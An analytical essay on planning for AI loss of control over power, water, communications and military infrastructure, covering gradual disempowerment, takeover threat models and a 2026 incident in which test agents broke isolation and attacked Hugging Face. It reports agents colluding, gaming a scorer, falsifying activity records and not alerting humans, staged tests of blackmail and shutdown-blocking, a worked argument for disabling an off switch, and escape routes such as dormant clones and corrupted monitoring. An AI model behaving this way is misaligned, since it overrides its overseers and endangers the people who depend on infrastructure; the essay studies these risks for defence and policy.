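# Planning around an unconstrained superintelligence controlling critical infrastructure

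## The extreme case and the less extreme ones

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including planning, persuasion and engineering. Nobody has built one, but some plans for the long-term future assume that such an agent exists, answers to no one and runs the systems a country needs to survive.

In the extreme case, an unconstrained superintelligence controls so much critical infrastructure that humans cannot reverse its control. "Unconstrained" means that no human order, safeguard, law or shutdown effectively limits the agent. For example, grid operators type commands, but the control software does not execute them. The telephone and data networks carry only the messages the agent lets through, some of which it has forged. Factories still run, but on the agent's orders, making the parts it needs. Drones follow its orders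 instead of their officers'. Engineers try to cut the power to its data centres, but either cannot reach them or discover copies running abroad.

### Four conditions

The extreme case requires four things to be true at once:

1. The agent is superintelligent.
2. Its goals conflict with human oversight.
3. No restraint on it works.
4. It controls critical infrastructure, and people cannot take that infrastructure back.

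Any of these conditions can hold without the others. A superintelligence might do exactly what its operators ask. A much weaker system can still work against oversight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which existing models deceived people and resisted shutdown. Restraints can fail against software with virtually no intelligence, such as a computer worm. People can lose the ability to regain control of a power grid simply because the last engineers who could run it by hand have retired.

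The four conditions affect each other's likelihood. Greater intelligence makes restraints easier to defeat, and an agent that already runs the grid is hard to shut down. But a planner who treats the four as one cannot see which condition a given measure addresses. A manual shut-off at a pumping station, for example, makes it much easier for people to take the station back but does not affect the agent's goals.

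### Losing control, and what it takes to hold it

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, expert statements and the technical literature, and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people can ever recover. The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires no clear path back to control.

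The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher adopts this definition. It is the more useful one for planners because "extremely costly" and "impossible" call for different work. People can still act during the event if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, they can rely only on what they did beforehand.

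Stix and colleagues offer a finer scale, built by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each is to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The extreme case doesn't fit this scale neatly, because control is permanently lost but the population may be alive and fed and have no say at all. Gruetzemacher allows for such a case, as he expects irrecoverable outcomes to range in severity from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

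Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would quickly endanger lives or the state. They fall into three groups: communication, production (including power and water), and military systems. Gruetzemacher lists what an out-of-control AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. These overlap heavily with the systems people depend on, so an agent that wrecks the grid to hurt people also cuts power to its own processors, and a government that cuts the power to stop the agent also cuts it to hospitals.

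People also use "control" loosely for three different things, which a water treatment plant illustrates. An agent has *access* if it can read the plant's data or send commands to its pumps. It has *control* if the pumps follow its commands even when the staff want something else. If a night-shift operator can close a valve by hand, the agent has access but not control. The agent can *sustain* the plant only if it can keep the plant running without people, which requires another way to deliver chlorine, replace worn bearings and keep the substation live.

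Most of the practical security advice concerns access. Stix and colleagues split access into affordances (the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world) and permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). A connection to a utility's pumps is an affordance. If the utility lets the AI read settings but not change them, it is limiting the AI's permissions, and that limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

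The ability to sustain infrastructure gets less attention and may matter more. According to The Sociable, researchers at RAND, the American policy research institute, identified four things an AI would need before it could threaten human extinction: the objective itself, integration with key cyber-physical systems (equipment in which software moves physical things), the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. The extreme case does not require an agent that aims at extinction, but it does seem to require one that can either survive without maintainers or keep a lasting hold over them, since technicians who can walk off the job can eventually reverse the agent's control. Robots could remove that weakness. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a single software update could make millions of robots already in use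 serve a hostile AI.

### Where the premise comes from

The fear of machines taking over is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) imagines people who worry that their machines will overtake them, though the machines in the novel never do. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 published after his death, Turing cited Butler when he suggested that machines would at some stage take control, but he did not discuss which systems they would run.

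*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described how machine intelligence could leave human intelligence far behind. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper therefore already touched on whether the agent's goals conflict with oversight, but it assumed that they would not.

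The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what happens if that assumption fails. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so nobody can count on a very capable agent to share human aims. He also introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority over all rivals to dominate them completely. An agent with that advantage could form what he called a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker. *Superintelligence 8*, a session of an online reading group on the book, summarises his takeover story. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while behaving well, and finally acts in the open.

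In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group debated how plausible it is that a clever AI could become dominant. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm rob the world unpunished. He accepted that a very fast, unexpected jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In a later comment, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the picture of machines fighting humans. He suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy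 and somehow ending up in charge when the fighting stopped. If he is right, the AI would gain control of much of its infrastructure through people who believe they are using the AI.

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science brought infrastructure to the front. Its paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on more than fifty experts and was not government policy, reasoned that a model can threaten humanity's existence only if it holds some power over high-impact systems, weapons and finance among them, whether people hand it that power or it takes the power for itself. The model must then be able to manipulate those systems while it defeats the countermeasures. The Office described three routes:

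- a self-improving agent pursues a harmful goal and avoids being switched off;
- one company's model comes to control, or underlie, many key systems and fails in unexpected ways;
- people hand over critical systems bit by bit until they depend irreversibly on something that they don't understand.

Only the first of these involves an agent that resists people. The Office found too little evidence to rule the danger out and reported that many experts considered it very unlikely. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, an account of the British government's warnings, more bluntly describes a model that "now controls critical infrastructure". It also reports the linguist Emily Bender's view that such warnings are irresponsible because they draw attention away from harms that people could fix today.

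### Where AI stands in October 2026

No publicly known system meets the definition of superintelligence, but AI has advanced a long way since 2023, when the Government Office for Science described autonomous agents that frequently got stuck in a loop. The strongest agents can now work for hours on demanding technical tasks without help, and the Office's updated *AI Scenarios 2030* describes large increases in capability, investment and adoption. Reliability has lagged behind. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, systems still invented facts and wrote flawed code, and no combination of existing methods eliminated these failures. The same report ties loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. A system could acquire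 those well before it outperformed the best humans at nearly everything, which is one reason to take the less extreme cases seriously in their own right.

### Four less extreme cases

A *local unauthorised act by an AI* is one that the system's operators did not permit, that happens in one place, and that people can stop. Suppose an agent maintains software for a regional water company. An access rule blocks its task, so it uses an engineer's credentials without permission, finishes the job and disables the alarm system in the process. Agents under test in 2026 went further and broke into the computers of outside organisations.

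In an *attack directed by humans with AI*, the threat comes from people, and the AI follows their orders without needing goals of its own. A hostile state might use AI agents to find flaws in a power grid's control software and then cut power to several cities. Stopping the people who give the orders would stop all or most of the attack.

Agents that spread across machines are harder to switch off, even if they fall short of superintelligence, because there is no single place to do it. In one scenario from the Office for Science's 2023 paper, open-source agents hijack data and computing power because doing so helps them complete users' tasks. If such agents could also copy themselves, defenders could spend months deleting copies from badly secured machines. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start up again once the emergency measures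 end.

Gradual dependence on AI involves no attacker. For example, a grid operator lets an AI balance supply and demand because it does so more cheaply, then stops training staff to do the job, and after fifteen years none of them can. The off switch still works, but pressing it would black out the region. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns of an early form of this, in which people who run national infrastructure rely on incorrect AI outputs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual emergence as the most likely form of loss of control in general. Gruetzemacher classifies long overdependence as accidental loss of control, rather than the adversarial kind in which an AI sets out to undermine people.

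The table shows how much of each condition a case needs.

| Case | Superintelligent agent | Goals conflict with oversight | No restraint works | Irreversible control of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local unauthorised act | No | On one task | Briefly, in one place | No |
| Attack directed by humans | No | No; the attackers' goals do the harm | Some safeguards fail | No |
| Spreading agents | No | Usually, though a person may have ordered the spread | In part; removal is slow and costly | No |
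| Gradual dependence | No | No | In part; shutdown works but costs too much to use | In effect, yes |
| Extreme case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Superintelligence is the only feature in the table that appears in the extreme case alone, so a government that prepares for all four less extreme cases will get no practice against an opponent that out-thinks everyone on its staff. It will get practice with disobedient software, failed safeguards and infrastructure that it cannot easily take back, though in milder forms and seldom together.

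### Planning for the extreme case and planning that includes it

Planning *for* the extreme case means granting all four conditions and asking what to do next. Taken literally, this leaves very little to do, because if people cannot reverse the agent's control, no response plan can reverse it. Gruetzemacher accordingly assigns no response or recovery plan to scenarios in which control is impossible to regain. He asks instead what people could build beforehand so that they could regain control in the same scenario, though with extreme losses. His examples include autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation, and rapid physical shut-offs for energy systems that stay in human hands. Planning for the extreme case thus becomes prevention, together with preparation for a slightly less extreme case in which people can still win, but with terrible losses. In his most severe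 class of measures against an adversarial AI, governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage.

A plan that merely includes the extreme case uses it as one test among several. The UK Government Office for Science works roughly this way. Its 2023 set had five scenarios for 2030. In one of them AI disappoints, and in another a company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, which some researchers fear could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenarios in the updated set range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Policymakers can test a proposal against each scenario to see where it would help, be useless or do damage.

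The two approaches lead to different spending. In its 2023 paper, the Office for Science argued that work on today's risks is good preparation for some future ones, and that it would be inefficient to chase unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear ones. That argument is persuasive when the risks share a remedy, but sometimes they don't. A grid that people can restart by hand would help after either a blackout caused by hackers or a takeover by a superintelligence, but only the takeover calls for a plan to black out the country on purpose.

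## How people could hand infrastructure over to AI

A company that owns a power grid can hand control to an AI one decision at a time, because the AI works faster or more cheaply than the staff. Each decision can look sensible to the people who approve it, and the AI can end up running the grid without having to break into it.

Suppose a dispatcher decides which power stations will run tomorrow. At first an AI suggests a schedule and she compares it with her own. After a year of good suggestions she stops making her own. Then the company lets the AI's schedule take effect unless she objects within ten minutes, and gives her five more regions to watch. She still has the authority to overrule the AI, but she can no longer tell a bad schedule from a good one without its help. When she retires, the company hires someone who has never made a schedule by hand.

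People may still have the authority to overrule an AI after they have lost the ability to run the system without it, so a planner needs to check both. The planner can learn who may overrule the AI from the company's rules, but needs a trial to find out how long the staff would take to take over and how badly the system would run in the meantime.

### Communication

Software already makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions in communication networks. Routers choose paths for data, and scheduling programs in cloud data centres assign jobs to machines. Much of this software follows rules that engineers wrote and can read, unlike a trained AI model, whose workings nobody can fully inspect. People have traditionally kept the slower decisions, such as whether to change a network's configuration. Handing over these decisions deserves the most attention, because if an operator lets an AI agent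 diagnose a fault, write the fix and install it across the country overnight, the engineers find out only after the fix is in place.

Delegation has gone further in information feeds, where ranking software chooses what each user sees while staff set policies and review disputed cases. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list product recommendation, trading and logistics among the choices people have already handed to algorithms. They expect AI to select and interpret much more of what people read and watch, and opting out could eventually become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer.

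In communication, "manual operation" means running a simpler automated system that people understand, because no staff could rank a large platform's posts by hand. The realistic fallback is a cruder rule, such as showing the newest posts first, and a platform could switch to it quickly if it had kept the code in working order. The same applies to routing.

People also use communication networks to control other infrastructure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that commands to an AI system and reports back from it will probably travel over ordinary internet equipment, where delays and transmission errors can interfere. If an AI also manages that equipment, an order to shut down the AI in a power station has to pass through a network that people don't directly run.

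### Production

Supply and demand for electricity have to match from second to second, so engineers handed the fastest decisions to machines long before modern AI. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to do by hand, and automatic controls continuously adjust generators' output. Dispatchers supervise, approve planned outages and deal with whatever the automation wasn't designed for. AI can improve the forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine that dispatchers use to schedule generation. If the AI fails, they can use a simpler forecast and keep more plants in reserve, which costs more.

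Water systems give people more time because tanks hold a reserve and workers can turn many valves by hand. How fast workers could take over depends mostly on their number. A company that has replaced its night shift with remote control would first have to get people to every pumping station. A highly automated factory may have no manual mode, in which case switching off the AI stops production.

Robots would extend delegation from decisions to physical work. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), the RAND paper mentioned earlier, describes two converging trends. The number of robots in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines, is set to grow. Meanwhile, researchers are building robotics foundation models, which learn from text, images and other data together and might eventually give one machine a wide range of skills. The paper describes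 a generally capable robot as plausible in the near future, although many practical problems remain.

Their main worry is hijacking, but their worst scenario also involves dependence on robots. Robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads to emergency crews. The country then needs trained people to repair the damage, but they may be scarce because robots have been doing much of that work. People may therefore have lost the ability to maintain the infrastructure, even if the attacker never becomes able to maintain it.

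The RAND paper argues that robots' benefits will outweigh the risks in most settings, and it doesn't call for stopping the trend. It says existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could manage those risks if companies follow it. Its preference for specialised robots seems sensible, since a hijacker can do less with a machine that only welds. But the paper also concedes that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on combining robotic capabilities would leave a country's competitiveness unharmed, and the same commercial pressure drives delegation.

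### Military systems

Armed forces face pressure to hand decisions to AI so that they can keep up with their enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In the United States, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. The announcement does not specify which decisions the drones will make.

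In military targeting, human approval can become a formality. Suppose an AI proposes targets and an officer must approve each one. The officer can study the images and question the analysts when three proposals arrive a day, but can do little except trust the system or stop it when three arrive a minute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the main dangers of AI even if the technology develops in an ordinary way. Liao likewise warns that, without clear limits on what must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He adds that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

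Jamming gives commanders a reason to delegate control of drones, because a drone that can finish its task without a radio link is harder to stop. The number of drones is another reason. If one operator supervises a hundred drones, a return to manual control leaves ninety-nine without a pilot. The force could switch in seconds, but it would lose most of its strength.

In June, US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Protecting skills is an unusual aim, because rules about AI in war more often concern who holds authority than whether that person can still do the job. Neither bill had passed by late November 2026, according to Frudd.

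### Nuclear decisions

Governments have gone furthest in reserving decisions for people in the case of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), which called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand over control. He called the principle a good place to start, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

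The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the sensors, the software that interprets their data or the networks that carry warnings and orders. A president could keep the decision and still base it on an AI's false report of incoming missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform a launch decision.

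On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the UN's summary, the resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated worldwide. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

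The vote shows that the nuclear-armed states have not accepted a common rule for the systems around the launch decision. Opposing the resolution does not mean supporting automated launch, and the United States had affirmed the narrower principle only a year before. The resolution put the matter on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, according to the text quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

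In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to extend their agreement on human control beyond nuclear weapons. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides had agreed to launch "no major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than the 2024 statement, but VOA notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who confirms a plan he has no time to read is arguably involved. Until the two governments write down what counts as a major operation and what the human must do, a planner should treat the 2024 statement as the firmer commitment.

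### The steps of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when delegation spreads through a whole society. Their argument is about the economy, culture and the state rather than control rooms, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.
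2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states fear falling behind rivals that automate their government and defence.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose leverage. A strike by workers whom AI can replace achieves little. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens, much as some oil states do now, and automated security forces cannot refuse an order on grounds of conscience.
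4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics, for example. If the state makes up for lost wages with payments, citizens come to depend on the state just as their hold over it weakens.
5. People become unable to direct resources or influence outcomes, and eventually they cannot recover that power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two end points. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because the economy no longer maintains the infrastructure people need to survive.

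One mechanism in the second step, called anticipatory disinvestment, applies directly to infrastructure. Once people expect AI to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it as a career. A country could then run short of grid engineers before any AI was good enough to replace them, and the shortage would become an argument for using the AI.

A whole civilisation could gradually come to depend on AI to run its infrastructure. Making each AI obedient would not prevent this, because each system can do exactly what its owner asks while people collectively lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

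Their evidence is mainly incentives and historical comparisons. They propose ways to measure the process, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised, but they don't show how much those figures have changed. The argument gives good reason to expect pressure to delegate to AI, but much less reason to expect delegation to happen at any particular speed.

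### What slows delegation down

The Federation of American Scientists describes a "normal technology" view, in which AI spreads unevenly, like steam or electricity, and institutions need time to adapt. It also considers an "autonomous power" view, in which AI systems may escape human control, and looks for policies that would work under both.

More obstacles slow the handover of control to AI in infrastructure than in most industries. A utility that blacks out a city faces lawsuits and perhaps the loss of its licence, so its managers have reason to keep a person they trust in charge. Safety certification also slows the handover, because inspectors approve a system after examining how it behaves, and an AI model may need a new examination after each update.

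I would not count on liability or certification to slow the handover to AI indefinitely. Liability favours human control only while people have the better safety record. Once an AI's record is better, a court might ask why the operator overruled it. Certification could also make an AI system hard to replace, because a regulator that takes five years to approve the system may take just as long to approve its replacement.

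Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the deeper objection that Kulveit and colleagues, like other writers on gradual decline, include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas he says real societies argue, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Expectations can also bring about what people fear, as when a bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of an AI takeover could set off a political conflict long before any AI was capable of taking over.

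Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic power would undermine political resistance. But Jedlička is right that this makes decline one possible path among several. His objection seems weaker for infrastructure than for society at large, because people mobilise against things they can see, such as layoffs or surveillance, and hardly anyone outside a water company knows whether its staff can still dose chlorine by hand. If the backlash comes after the last trained operator has retired, legislators could pass a law against the AI, but nobody would be able to run the plant without it.

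### How supervised systems slip out of control

Systems-safety analysis explains how control can fail even when a human supervisor is present. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* sends commands through an *actuator* to a *controlled process*, and a *sensor* sends back information about the process. The controller also has a *process model*, which is their understanding of how the process works. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as designed.

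STPA, the method of analysis based on STAMP, starts from the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst maps the control loop, looks for orders that could be unsafe, and traces why someone might give or omit them. Barrett and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations. The overseers can go wrong in four ways:

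- they leave an inadequate agent in service;
- they change the agent when it needs no change and introduce new errors;
- they withdraw it too late;
- they put it back into service too soon.

These errors could have several causes. The overseers may depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using its output despite its mistakes. They may not notice that its abilities have changed, or that the plotters have adopted a new code. The agent might predict which conversations they will sample and behave well only in those. It might also ignore an instruction because it understands the task better than they do. For example, if they order it to flag every use of a common word, it might refuse because the false alarms would swamp the staff. If the overseers don't understand this and force it to comply, they make an attack more likely.

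People could lose control of infrastructure by coming to depend on the AI that runs it. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take an AI offline but will not, because an essential service would stop or because powerful people have invested in the AI. If the AI acts faster than its supervisors can respond, they have to predict what it will do, and their predictions may be poor. After a few years without an accident, an organisation can also conclude that its safeguards were unnecessary when it was in fact lucky.

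Leveson's work suggests that this last kind of decay is common. Staff grow complacent, their understanding of the system goes out of date, and weaknesses build up until an event exposes them together. Investigators then tend to respond to the event instead of changing the habits that let the weaknesses build up. Regular audits and a formal review of every change can find the decay earlier.

The study's worked example is invented, and its detailed analysis covers one set of human controllers and one system in operation, leaving out regulators, groups of AI agents and malicious people. It therefore shows how control could fail, but not how often it does. The study also leaves open whether the method would work for a superintelligence. It suggests that even then, if an analyst cannot draw any control loop that would work, the designers will have learned that they should not build the system.

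### The distance from the extreme case

No superintelligence exists yet, and people have handed over far less control of infrastructure than the extreme case assumes. Automated systems make many of the fast decisions, but people still own the equipment and have the authority to change or disconnect it. People also repair it, and general-purpose robots that could replace maintenance crews are not yet practical.

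It is harder to judge how close people are to losing the ability to run infrastructure without AI. A country could keep every formal power to overrule its AI systems but lose the skills needed to use those powers, and it might not find out until it needed to. A utility can test how close it is to that point by switching off one AI system under supervision, on a mild day with low demand, and timing how long the staff take to manage without it.

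## How an AI could take control without permission

People could hand an AI control of infrastructure step by step, but an AI could also take control without permission. It would need a reason to seek control and the ability to get it. Until 2026, most of the evidence on both points came from theory and staged tests. Then AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations several times, and investigators could read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked.

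### Why an AI might seek control

The standard argument is that, whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve more with money, computing power and access to other systems, and can achieve nothing after someone shuts it down. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. The argument doesn't assume malice or a love of power. Saying that an agent "seeks" or "wants" a result here means only that it regularly picks actions that bring the result about.

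Suppose an agent always chooses whatever makes it most likely to finish its task. Suppose also that it has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down first. Its overall chance of finishing is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it could disable the off switch, it would no longer risk being shut down, but its chance of finishing would fall from 90% to 85%. Because 85% is still higher than 72%, it would disable the switch, whatever its task was.

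The agent would leave the switch alone if it cared about permission enough to outweigh the 13 points it would gain by interfering. It would also do so if an attempt would probably fail and lead to an immediate shutdown, or if the task took ten minutes and nobody was likely to interrupt. So the argument applies best to an agent that pursues long-term goals, has the opportunity to interfere and gives little weight to permission.

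Critics reply that trained systems need not have goals like that. Developers train a model by rewarding good results on a huge number of separate tasks. This may produce a collection of habits that depend on the situation, with no single aim across tasks. Such a model would have no reason to gather resources for later. But developers want agents that can work for days without giving up, and training for persistence could make an agent more like the kind the argument describes.

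Staged tests haven't settled whether an AI would try to take control without permission. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* lists several from 2025. In one, an Anthropic model learned that it would be shut down and attempted blackmail. In another, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown. But testers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that no company found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in ordinary use. It is a second-hand summary of a review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems.

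### What taking control would require

An AI that had broken into one computer would still be a long way from controlling infrastructure. It would have to:

- enter other systems that it has no permission to use;
- persist in them after the owners notice and respond;
- spread, by copying itself or drawing in other agents, until no single shutdown could end it;
- acquire money and computing power, because a large model needs expensive processors that somebody pays for;
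- enlist people, whether they know it or not, for work that software cannot do.

Failure at one of these limits the rest. For example, an agent that copies itself widely cannot run those copies without computing power.

AISI tests how well AI models can break into systems on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed the attack. The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack. AISI also told the model to attack, so the result is evidence of ability, not motive.

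In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to replicate itself. These include obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so current systems would probably score at least this well.

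### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. From 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

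OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI then stopped the tests, locked away the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs.

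Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The agents tried riskier and riskier ways to cheat instead of giving up.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a general way to produce the answers, but they kept going because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most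 hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators examined the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
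| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the reasons and the investigators did not check its work in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

Even so, the attack is the best evidence so far about why an AI might seek control. Two-thirds of the sample wanted broadly useful access, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. A built-in drive for self-preservation would not explain that, but instrumental convergence can, since it predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown only when staying on serves its goal.

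The agents' goals were unstable, as the critics had said, but this gave little protection. Agents that began with one task each drifted into working for the group, and OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The group could pursue an aim after individual agents had stopped, because they passed it on with their notes.

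Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried. Agents falsified small parts of their own activity records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators had. Their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer and only rarely about fooling people. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents waited or reported the problem on the message board.

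People who studied the incident closely disagree about how alarming it is. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay, writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and corrupt the company's monitoring. The company hands them more and more of its work, and eventually governments and armed forces depend on systems that the agents control. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up the hidden operation.

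Cotra's percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, and the later stages rely on people handing over far more to AI than they have so far. The agents in July were pursuing a test score, which would give them little use for a power grid once the test was over. Nobody has yet shown an AI gathering resources for a purpose that outlasts its task. It is harder to dismiss Cotra's point that the agents were hardly trying to hide from human investigators and could easily have done more.

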